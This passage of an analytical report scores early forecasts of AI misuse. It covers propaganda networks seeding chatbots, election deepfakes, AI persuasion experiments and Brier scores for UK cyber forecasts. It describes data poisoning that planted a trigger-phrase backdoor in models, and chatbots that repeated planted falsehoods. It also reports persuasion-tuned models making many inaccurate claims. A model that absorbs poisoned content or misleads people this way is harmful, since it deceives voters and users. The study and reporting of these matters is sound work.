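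A newer tactic is to publish material that other people's chatbots will repeat. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, has very few human readers; the web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that its English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. Yet *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used claims that the network was known to have spread, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda when answering questions about the news in general.

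The Pravda network's articles can reach a chatbot through web search or its training data. They can also reach it indirectly through Wikipedia, because contributors have cited Pravda sites there and AI companies train models on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini.

An AI company can stop its chatbot from consulting a known propaganda site, but removing what a model has already learned is harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that this requires retraining the whole model, and cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model's answers. That research is weak evidence about propaganda, because the models were trained to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine would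 be much harder, since its training data contain a huge number of competing accounts.

Goldstein and colleagues partly foresaw this tactic. They wrote that propagandists might manipulate legitimate chatbots, and they mentioned research on "poisoning" language models, though neither point was in their list of seven changes.

Propagandists also use AI to run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic found groups that created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary users' and had them promote the same political view over the course of a week. Fake grassroots support is much older than language models, but a model makes it easier to give each account its own voice. In a more unusual case, the data center operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about the failures of US policy.

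### Better English, but a new trail of evidence

Language models have removed some of the mistakes that revealed propaganda as foreign. The people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write, contained this kind of mistake. It called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

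Fluent text may be more credible, but it doesn't necessarily change more minds. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 predictions, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda, but she considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

Goldstein and colleagues expected varied wording to make campaigns harder to find, but they did not emphasise how much propagandists would reveal to the company whose AI they used. The Dark Clark operators discussed pay, hiring and firing in the reports they wrote with ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI conclude that they controlled the think tank. OpenAI uncovered the International Burke Institute operation after it started investigating AI-generated social media posts. Anthropic says it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built", before any social network could notice it.

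Some operators tried to hide their use of AI by removing long dashes, which many people associate with chatbots. This garbled a Godsin article on a website in Ghana.

Investigators found CopyCop even though it used its own models, but nobody knows how many similar operations they have missed. Careful propagandists have good reason to avoid commercial chatbots, so takedown reports probably overrepresent the careless ones.

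## Did AI-made content flood the internet or sway elections?

Forecasters worried about AI's effect on public debate predicted that synthetic content would flood the internet, that it would disrupt elections, and that AI would produce more persuasive messages. By one measure, AI now writes about half of new web articles, but few of them appear in search results. Reviews of the 2024 elections found no case in which AI-made content demonstrably changed the result. The evidence on persuasion is stronger, though it comes from experiments that paid people to read or chat.

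### The 90% prediction

The most repeated estimate of how much online content AI would generate comes from Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes published before ChatGPT came out. It says "experts" estimate that "as much as 90 % of online content may be synthetically generated" by 2026. The footnote cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*. Europol had also held workshops with more than 80 law enforcement specialists, but the report does not attribute the figure to them or explain how anyone arrived at it.

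The qualifiers "as much as" and "may" make the estimate almost impossible to refute, since even a share of 20% would be consistent with it. Europol also defined synthetic media as anything "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could include a photo that a phone had automatically sharpened. These qualifications got lost as the number spread. Harrison's article quoted Europol accurately, but its headline was "Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026".

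The best-known measurement is from Graphite, an agency that helps websites rank higher in search engines. It found that AI wrote 52% of new online articles, according to The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows*. Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of web pages and ran them through an AI detector. It reported that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for those error rates with the formula for AI-written emails lowers the estimate to about 50%. The true share could be higher if the detector misses more AI text when other models write it or people edit it.

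The AI share had been roughly level for a year when Graphite's data ended in May 2025. If 90% was a forecast about articles, it was far too high. But Graphite did not count videos, pictures or social media posts, and nobody has a comparable measurement for online content as a whole. A single percentage also doesn't capture how people combine their own writing with AI's. A computer scientist quoted by UTS (2026), an Australian university, calls the relationship between human and AI writing "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy".

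AI-generated articles make up a much smaller share of search results than of what websites publish. UTS reports a second Graphite study in which 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search were AI-generated, as were 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, used in their answers. If the 52% and the 14% described the same pool of articles, a human-written article would be more than six times as likely to rank as an AI-written one. The real advantage is probably smaller, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT existed.

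Social media may be different, since a feed can push a synthetic video to millions of people who never searched for it. Fact-checkers offer some evidence because they tend to pick claims that are already spreading. EDMO (2025), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, looked at 1,722 fact-checking articles from October 2025 and found that a record percentage were about AI-generated content. This suggests that a growing share of false stories use AI. It doesn't show that people are seeing more false stories in total, because propagandists may be using AI pictures where they would once have used old photographs.

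### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict. The ranking, based on a survey of 1,490 experts, covered false information of every kind, whether or not AI was involved. It measured how worried the experts were rather than how likely they thought any particular event was, so no election result could have proved it wrong.

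Other warnings concerned the 2024 election in the United States. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that people expected it to be the "first AI election", with floods of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. This seemed to be coming true that January, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days, and that sixteen states passed laws on AI.

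The Alan Turing Institute's think tank published three reviews of AI-enabled election interference, all called *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024). The first found signs of such interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The second found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The last, published after the US presidential election, found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result, but attributed this mainly to a lack of data.

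Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the sceptics of 2023, examined 78 cases of political AI content in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The cases came from a database that Wired had compiled on elections around the world. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, they worked out how somebody could have made similar content without AI, and concluded that it would usually have been cheap. An impressionist, for instance, could have recorded the Biden call.

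This is good evidence that the known deepfakes of 2024 added little to what campaigns could already do. But the database could include only fakes that somebody had noticed, and the essay counts a deepfake that reached a few hundred people the same as one that reached millions.

American researchers who reviewed the campaign reached similar conclusions. Paul Barrett of New York University, quoted by the journalism institute Poynter (2024), thought generative AI had not been needed to mislead voters. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University saw no "massive eleventh hour campaign" about polling places that affected turnout. The AI-made claims that spread furthest mostly supported stories that were already popular.

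Janjeva and colleagues worried in 2023 about fakes in the last hours before a vote. The closest match came in Slovakia that September, when a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the election circulated two days before polling. His party lost, but nobody has established that the recording caused the loss. Online manipulation did far more damage in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. The intelligence documents behind that decision mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution matters more than the ability to make fakes.

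US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described a classified assessment of the 2024 election. According to anonymous sources, the assessment found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. American agencies often reserve the word "interference" for attacks on voting itself, such as changing the count, so the assessment may provide little evidence about whether Russian videos changed anyone's vote.

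### The American midterms of 2026

AI was much more visible in the US congressional elections of November 2026, largely because campaigns used it openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads made or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) provides the figures for May and September, and Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) provides those for October.

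| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | Not listed here |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final spending total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for 90% of the ads.

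The 3,000-fold increase is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, so the AI ads the researchers found accounted for less than 3% of the money. The true share is higher, because they identified these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI. They would miss an ad with an ordinary video and a ChatGPT-written script, which is the kind of use most relevant to language models.

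Much of the content was crude satire. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad by a conservative group, viewed millions of times, in which the Texas Democrat James Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children. Few viewers would have thought the performance was real, but the ad could still mislead them about Talarico's views. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that another Texas Democrat, Jasmine Crockett, used AI to make the crowd in one of her ads look bigger. This less dramatic use may be more deceptive, because viewers have no obvious reason to doubt a large crowd. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

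Foreign propagandists also took part. For weeks, deepfake celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

The best-documented foreign fake also targeted Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar lie about the Democratic vice-presidential candidate in 2024. The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated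 the accusation to people who asked about it. The AI summary above Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation.

These chatbots usually handle election falsehoods better. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. In another study, six chatbots did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. Journalists had been debunking those theories for years, but nobody had yet published a rebuttal of the new accusation. For the first few hours after a propagandist spreads a new lie, a chatbot may therefore find nothing that contradicts it.

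Talarico won by 12 points, according to *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026). His victory doesn't prove that the video had no effect, because he might have won by slightly more without it. The two sides spent $560 million on the race, so any effect of a single video would be hard to detect in the result. His opponents also spread a rumour that he was in a mental hospital in Ohio. That rumour needed no AI, and the hospital discredited it within hours by denying that it had ever treated him.

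### Can AI change people's minds?

Goldstein, who also worked on the 2023 propaganda forecast, tested the persuasiveness of AI-written articles with Chao and other colleagues in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians rather than terrorists. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 American adults and measured how many agreed with each claim.

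| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |

GPT-3's articles had about five-sixths of the effect of the originals, and could match them when a person improved the model's instructions or threw out its weaker drafts. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists, particularly with an editor. These results support that view, since GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.

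The claims were about subjects on which many Americans would have had no firm opinion, and people answered immediately after reading. In an election, most voters already know which party they prefer and also hear from the other side, so the large effects do not mean that an article can move a fifth of voters from one party to another.

Conversation seems to be more persuasive than articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 political issues. For comparison, some people instead read a 200-word message from a model.

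Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it wrote, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A conversation shifted opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a message. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence that the participant could not easily answer.

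This made the models less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by almost 16 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to deceive did not make it any more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones. A propagandist would not mind this, but a legitimate campaign that used such a chatbot could unintentionally spread falsehoods.

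### Paid participants and ordinary voters

Persuasion experiments measure how a message affects people who receive it in full, but not how many people would do so outside the experiment. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues they talked to the model for about nine minutes on average. Somebody scrolling through a social media feed can skip a political post in a second and has no reason to start a debate with a stranger. Those who do stop often agree with the post already.

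The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If chatbots had shifted the opinions of all these users by 10 points in the same direction, the average opinion among all adults would have shifted by 0.8 points. If 40% of the effect lasted a month, about 0.3 points would have remained after that month.

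Even that is a generous estimate of the effect in 2026, because most people asked chatbots factual questions, such as when the election was, rather than whom to vote for. Ordinary chatbots also don't normally campaign for one side. But 8% understates how many people read AI-written answers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites a survey by an American association of political consultants in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. These summaries appear above search results without people having to look for them, and people may not think of them as chatbots.

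The 10-point effect also doesn't mean that votes would swing by 10 points. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a policy still opposes it, and may vote based on other issues.

A covert propagandist with a persuasive chatbot would still need people to talk to it. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, and could influence many more people by changing how it answers political questions. Forecasters in 2023 mostly imagined outsiders misusing a model, so their predictions did not cover this risk well.

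### How the sceptics' forecast held up

The 2024 elections fit the prediction by Simon, Altay and Mercier that generative AI would have modest effects on misinformation at best. Old photographs, edited videos and plain false statements continued to mislead people, and the known deepfakes mostly matched what their audiences already believed. In the British experiments, personalising arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, as the sceptics had expected.

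The sceptics were less convincing about chatbots that build relationships with people, which they had set aside as speculative. The British experiments and the use of chatbots in romance scams have since made that view harder to defend. No known propaganda campaign has won over many voters this way, so their forecast has not failed, but their reasons for it are now weaker.

The sceptics also paid more attention to the supply of false stories than to chatbots as a source of information. In the Talarico case, when people asked a chatbot whether a rumour was true, it could repeat the rumour in its answer. People who check claims this way are the kind of careful readers the sceptics were relying on.

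People who disagree with the sceptics usually reply that nobody has measured the effects properly, which is a strong argument for small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in how people vote, researchers would need to randomly assign about 157,000 people to see the AI content and another 157,000 not to. No study of election deepfakes has come near that size, yet a half-point change could decide a close election. The public record would look much the same whether AI content had an effect that small or none at all.

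The argument is much weaker for large effects. A study could detect a 10-point change with only about 400 people in each group, and a change that size would probably also create a gap between polls and results that analysts could not otherwise explain. The lack of evidence from 2024 therefore counts heavily against the more dramatic warnings, but hardly at all against the possibility that AI changed a few votes in a thousand.

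Foreign campaigns also became harder to detect before the midterms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened. A lack of reported campaigns is therefore weaker evidence that there were none. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) adds that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later, just as the Trump campaign's work with the data company Cambridge Analytica became widely known only after the 2016 election. Those later revelations showed what Cambridge Analytica had done with people's data, but they did not show that it had changed the result.

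Deepfakes may also lead people to stop believing genuine evidence, a harm that counting fakes would miss. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a real crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. He could do this without a deepfake because his audience knew that deepfakes existed. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School argues that Americans were already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Trust was falling before ChatGPT came out, so AI's contribution is as hard to isolate here as in the fraud statistics.

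## How do the forecasts score when probabilities are put on them?

Six British predictions about misuse each included a probability word and a deadline that has passed. On a scale where lower is better, they average 0.12 if one credible case is enough to count a prediction as true, and 0.54 if full proof is required. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were better than that under the first rule and much worse under the second.

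### From a word to a score

Resolution means deciding, by a stated rule and source, whether a predicted event happened. The Brier score is then the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1. The scores below use the midpoint of each range on the UK's probability yardstick.

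| Term | Midpoint | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.95 |
| Highly likely | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Likely | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Unlikely | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If they believe that the chance is p but announce f, their expected score is

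p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects to score 0.21. Announcing 95% instead raises that to 0.27.

### Six predictions under two rules

Under the strict rule in the next table, a prediction counts as true only if public evidence shows that all of it happened, including AI's contribution. Under the generous rule, a partial case or a single credible one is enough.

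| Prediction | Probability | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 (UK government) | 30% | No: 0.09 | Yes: 0.49 |
| Less sophisticated attackers will carry out attacks previously beyond them (UK government) | 97.5% | No: 0.95 | Yes: 0.0006 |
| Criminal use of AI will make eight crimes more frequent and sophisticated (UK government) | 85% | No: 0.72 | Yes: 0.02 |
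| AI will increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks (NCSC) | 97.5% | No: 0.95 | Yes: 0.0006 |
| AI-assisted break-ins will add to the ransomware threat (NCSC) | 65% | No: 0.42 | Yes: 0.12 |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 (NCSC) | 30% | No: 0.09 | No: 0.09 |
| **Average** | | **0.54** | **0.12** |

For automated hacking, the strict rule requires a real attack carried out entirely by AI, and there is no public evidence of one by the end of 2025. The generous rule also accepts an attack carried out almost entirely by AI. The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 could qualify under that rule, because AI carried out about 80–90% of it, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). Counting it stretches the meaning of "fully"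 and worsens the score of any forecaster who called automated hacking unlikely. If "by 2025" meant before the year began, the answer is no under both rules.

The choice of rule matters most for the NCSC's near-certain prediction that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. Under the generous rule, one attack that AI made larger is enough, and the breach of Mexican government agencies qualifies. The strict rule requires an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI and how much damage they would have done. Nobody has that estimate, so a "no" under the strict rule means that the increase is unproven, not that it didn't happen. The marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that Martin reported came too late to count.

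The prediction about less sophisticated attackers covers more than hacking. By the end of 2025, people with no technical knowledge could use free deepfake services, so the prediction counts as correct under the generous rule. The strict rule requires beginners to have broken into computers in significant numbers, and researchers found little sign of that on criminal forums.

Listing eight crimes makes the forecast harder to get right. If the crimes were independent, a forecaster would have to be 98% sure of each to be 85% sure of all eight. In practice they are related, because a better model can help with several at once. The evidence for ransomware under the generous rule is thin, consisting mainly of 16 complaints to the FBI that mention AI.

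Only the prediction about advanced uses scores the same either way, because hackers in 2024 mostly used AI for technical support.

Using midpoints affects the scores much less than the choice of rule does. "Almost certain" covers 95–100%, so a failed prediction with that label scores between 0.90 and 1.00. The treatment of missing evidence matters more. Three of the strict verdicts (on the eight crimes, volume and impact, and ransomware) are "no" mainly because nobody has isolated AI's effect, and leaving them out lowers the strict average from 0.54 to 0.38.

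Adding easy predictions also improves the average. The UK government thought it highly unlikely that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025, which was correct and scores 0.02. The government was almost certain that companies would release larger, better models, which scores 0.0006. Neither prediction is about misuse, but including both would lower the strict average to 0.41.

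Canada's electronic spy agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), made a similarly safe prediction in December 2023. It judged that synthetic content about national elections would "almost certainly increase in the next two years", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Generative AI increasingly used for threats to Canadian democracy* (2023). The content did increase, and CSE's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) lists generative AI "polluting the information ecosystem" as a global trend. But the near-perfect score is little evidence of the agency's foresight, because any increase would have made the prediction true.

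### Why BlackBerry's 51% has no score

In BlackBerry's survey, 51% of respondents expected a successful attack credited to ChatGPT within a year. That figure is a share of people, but a Brier score is calculated from a probability, and the same 51% could come from groups with very different beliefs. If those who said yes thought an attack 95% likely and the rest thought it 45% likely, the average probability would be about 70%. If the two groups thought it 55% and 5% likely, the average would be about 30%.

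Treating each answer as a certainty can't measure accuracy, because the average score is almost the same whether or not such an attack happened. If none happened, the 51% who expected one each score 1 and everyone else scores 0, for an average of 0.51. If one did happen, the average is 0.49.

A bare majority of the survey's respondents expected trouble by January 2024, and another 27% expected it in the following year. Hackers were still using language models mainly for research and simple scripts in early 2024, so the typical forecast was probably too early. A better survey would have asked each respondent for a probability. This one is more useful as a record of how worried the industry was. Of the respondents, 82% said they already planned to defend their organisations against AI-assisted attacks, and 48% said they would consider buying AI-based security before the end of 2023.

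### Can a warning be wrong?

Europol made at least seven predictions about crime and policing in March 2023. Five were about phishing and disinformation, help with coding, more advanced criminal uses, dark AI, and beginners. Europol also expected language models to increasingly affect police work, and thought that combining chatbots with software that makes synthetic media could create new uses.

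None of the seven predictions can be scored, because none has a probability or a date more precise than "the near future" or "the coming years". Splitting the sentences differently would change the number of predictions, but still none could be scored. Reading "may" as 50% would not help much, since a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Europol may not have meant its warning to be scored as a forecast. ASIS International quotes a press release in which Europol said it aimed to raise awareness of potential misuse and to help AI companies "build in better safeguards". If the companies had heeded the warning and crime had stayed flat, the warning would have succeeded even though the forecast was wrong. Forum users said that safety restrictions did hinder beginners, so this possibility is not just theoretical.

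Forecasters can credit a warning with preventing the harm they predicted only if there is evidence that somebody acted because of the warning and that harm then fell where they acted. Restrictions on ChatGPT, for example, cannot explain why a crime stayed rare among people who ran unrestricted models on their own computers. Nobody has shown that AI companies tightened their safeguards because of Europol's report, and OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 for criminal uses in 2022.

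A warning can also be worth giving when the event will probably not happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fraud wave that would cost $100 million, and a $2 million campaign would prevent half the damage. The campaign would save $5 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance were 2%, it would save only $1 million on average and would not be worth running. Readers therefore need to know the probability even if the purpose is to warn them. Warnings can also do harm, and the UK government acknowledged that "disproportionate public anxiety" could prevent some of AI's benefits.

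One solution is to forecast both what will happen if companies do nothing and what will happen if they take a particular precaution. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, but the difference between the two shows how much the forecaster expects the precaution to help.

### How intelligence analysts usually do

Intelligence forecasts can be scored properly when they are specific. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts then judged what had happened.

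The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes broke the score into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would score 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 by giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, meaning that their probabilities didn't exactly match how often events happened. With perfect calibration, events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

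The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their forecasts would have matched reality better if they had said 90% instead of 75%, and 100% instead of 90%. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same fault in 2,013 forecasts after converting their wording, such as "likely", to numbers.

These results suggest that intelligence agencies can forecast well, but they don't show that the British forecasts about AI were accurate. The Canadian forecasts mostly concerned events that experts could recognise afterwards, while the British ones concerned the effect of a new technology on crime. Six forecasts are also far too few to measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated agency should get about one in 40 of its "almost certain" predictions wrong, so a single failure is only weak evidence of poor calibration.

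About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes scored these outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in a separate check, the average score rose only to 0.090. Another 16% of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" and had no number. Treating those as 50% gave an average of 0.097.

Vagueness matters much more for the British predictions, because the outcomes of five of the six depend on which rule is used. Counting those five outcomes as 0.5 gives an average score of 0.12, the same as under the generous rule. But this favors forecasters, because the penalty for each of those predictions can't exceed 0.25, even if the forecaster was completely certain.

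### Questions on forecasting sites

Forecasting sites avoid some of these problems by publishing the resolution rule before people answer. In June 2023, the site now known as the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Meta would say in any of its reports for that year that a language model may have been used in an influence operation. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* (2023), the final forecast of 135 people was 16%. Meta didn't say this in any of the reports, so the forecast scores 0.03.

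One of the reports described a Turkish operation whose fake accounts had profile photos probably made by AI, but the site ruled in October that images would not count. If images had counted, the 16% forecast would have scored 0.71, though forecasters would presumably have given a higher probability if they had known that images would count.

On the prediction market Manifold, *Will we find out in 2023 about a nation state using LLMs* asked whether the public would learn that year that a state had used language models for propaganda. The person who resolved it thought many states had already done this, but answered no because no public evidence showed both that a state was responsible and that a model had written the messages. Users argued over whether a Chinese state outlet's video featuring ChatGPT was enough for a yes, and whether propaganda had to be deceptive.

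Most questions about hacking set a high bar. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether such an attack would happen before 2025. According to Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, which copied the question, the attack had to kill someone, cause at least $10 million in damage, or stop a medical facility, government facility or large company from carrying out basic functions. The answer was no, and the closing forecast of 0.4% scores almost zero. But closing forecasts are a weak test, because little time remains for an attack to happen. On a version of the Metaculus question with a deadline of 30 September 2024, 32 forecasters gave 35%, which scores 0.12.

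Forecasters did worse on the timing of harm from AI agents. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 people forecast the date of the first report that someone had used an agent to do significant real-world harm. Their median was 5 May 2024, and they put only a 25% chance on the report coming after 13 January 2025. Metaculus has not resolved the question. If the data theft and extortion that Anthropic reported in August 2025 was the first such case, the median was about 15 months too early.

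Experts who attended a June 2023 seminar for US officials expected faster change than regular forecasters did. *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials* (Frick, 2023) compares the two groups' answers to six questions about AI and disinformation. The experts gave higher probabilities on all six, including 54% against 36% for further bans on AI models. If no such ban followed, the experts' Brier score on that question would be 0.29 and the regular forecasters' 0.13, where lower is better. If one did, the scores would be 0.21 and 0.41.

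The low probabilities on forecasting sites are consistent with the British agencies' near-certainty, since a person could give a 0.4% chance to a major AI-assisted attack and a 97.5% chance to some increase in attacks. Both groups mostly avoided questions about moderate effects, such as whether AI would raise fraud losses by more than 10%.

### The NCSC's revision of May 2025

The NCSC updated its forecast after 16 months, before the original two years were over.

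| Subject | NCSC, January 2024 | NCSC, May 2025, to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain to increase | Highly likely to increase |
| Area where AI matters most | Phishing and other social engineering | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | No separate forecast | Unlikely |
| Help for beginners | Significant in phishing | From a low base, in gathering information and disrupting services |
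| Surprises | Assumed no significant breakthrough | "Technical surprise is likely" |

The biggest change in the NCSC's forecasts was the move from phishing to software flaws. The NCSC did not score its earlier forecast or explain why its view had changed.

It is unclear whether the NCSC had become less confident about the volume of attacks. In one passage it called an increase in volume and impact highly likely, but it still wrote in its main findings that AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity". Scoring the prediction at 85% for "highly likely" instead of 97.5% for "almost certainly" raises the penalty by about 0.02 if the prediction comes true and lowers it by 0.23 if it doesn't. The lower figure gives a better expected score if the true chance is below about 91%.

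The new forecast about automation is more precise than the UK government's 2023 version because it covers only advanced attacks that are fully automated from beginning to end. Its time limit, "to 2027", is as ambiguous as "by 2025" was. At a probability of 30%, the forecast will score 0.09 if no such attack happens and 0.49 if one does.

In the revision, the NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures stayed the same or lagged behind. The forecast can't be scored if defenders keep up, because its condition won't have been met.

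NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* later extended the agency's outlook to 2028. Its "highly likely" forecast of a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure would score 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Before the forecast can be scored, somebody will need to define "AI-powered" and decide whose judgement counts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did this for its question about state-backed attacks on infrastructure before July 2026. It listed the kinds of organisation that could attribute an attack, accepted credible reports that called it "AI-enabled", and gave examples of sufficient disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. The final forecast was 4% and no qualifying attack happened, so the score was 0.002.

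## Which forecasting habits led to overestimates, and which to underestimates?

Forecasters usually overestimated misuse when they examined one step of a crime and assumed the rest would follow, and usually underestimated it when they assumed language models would keep the limits they had in 2023. Some documents contained both mistakes, and most of the habits behind them had some merit.

### From a demonstration to a crime

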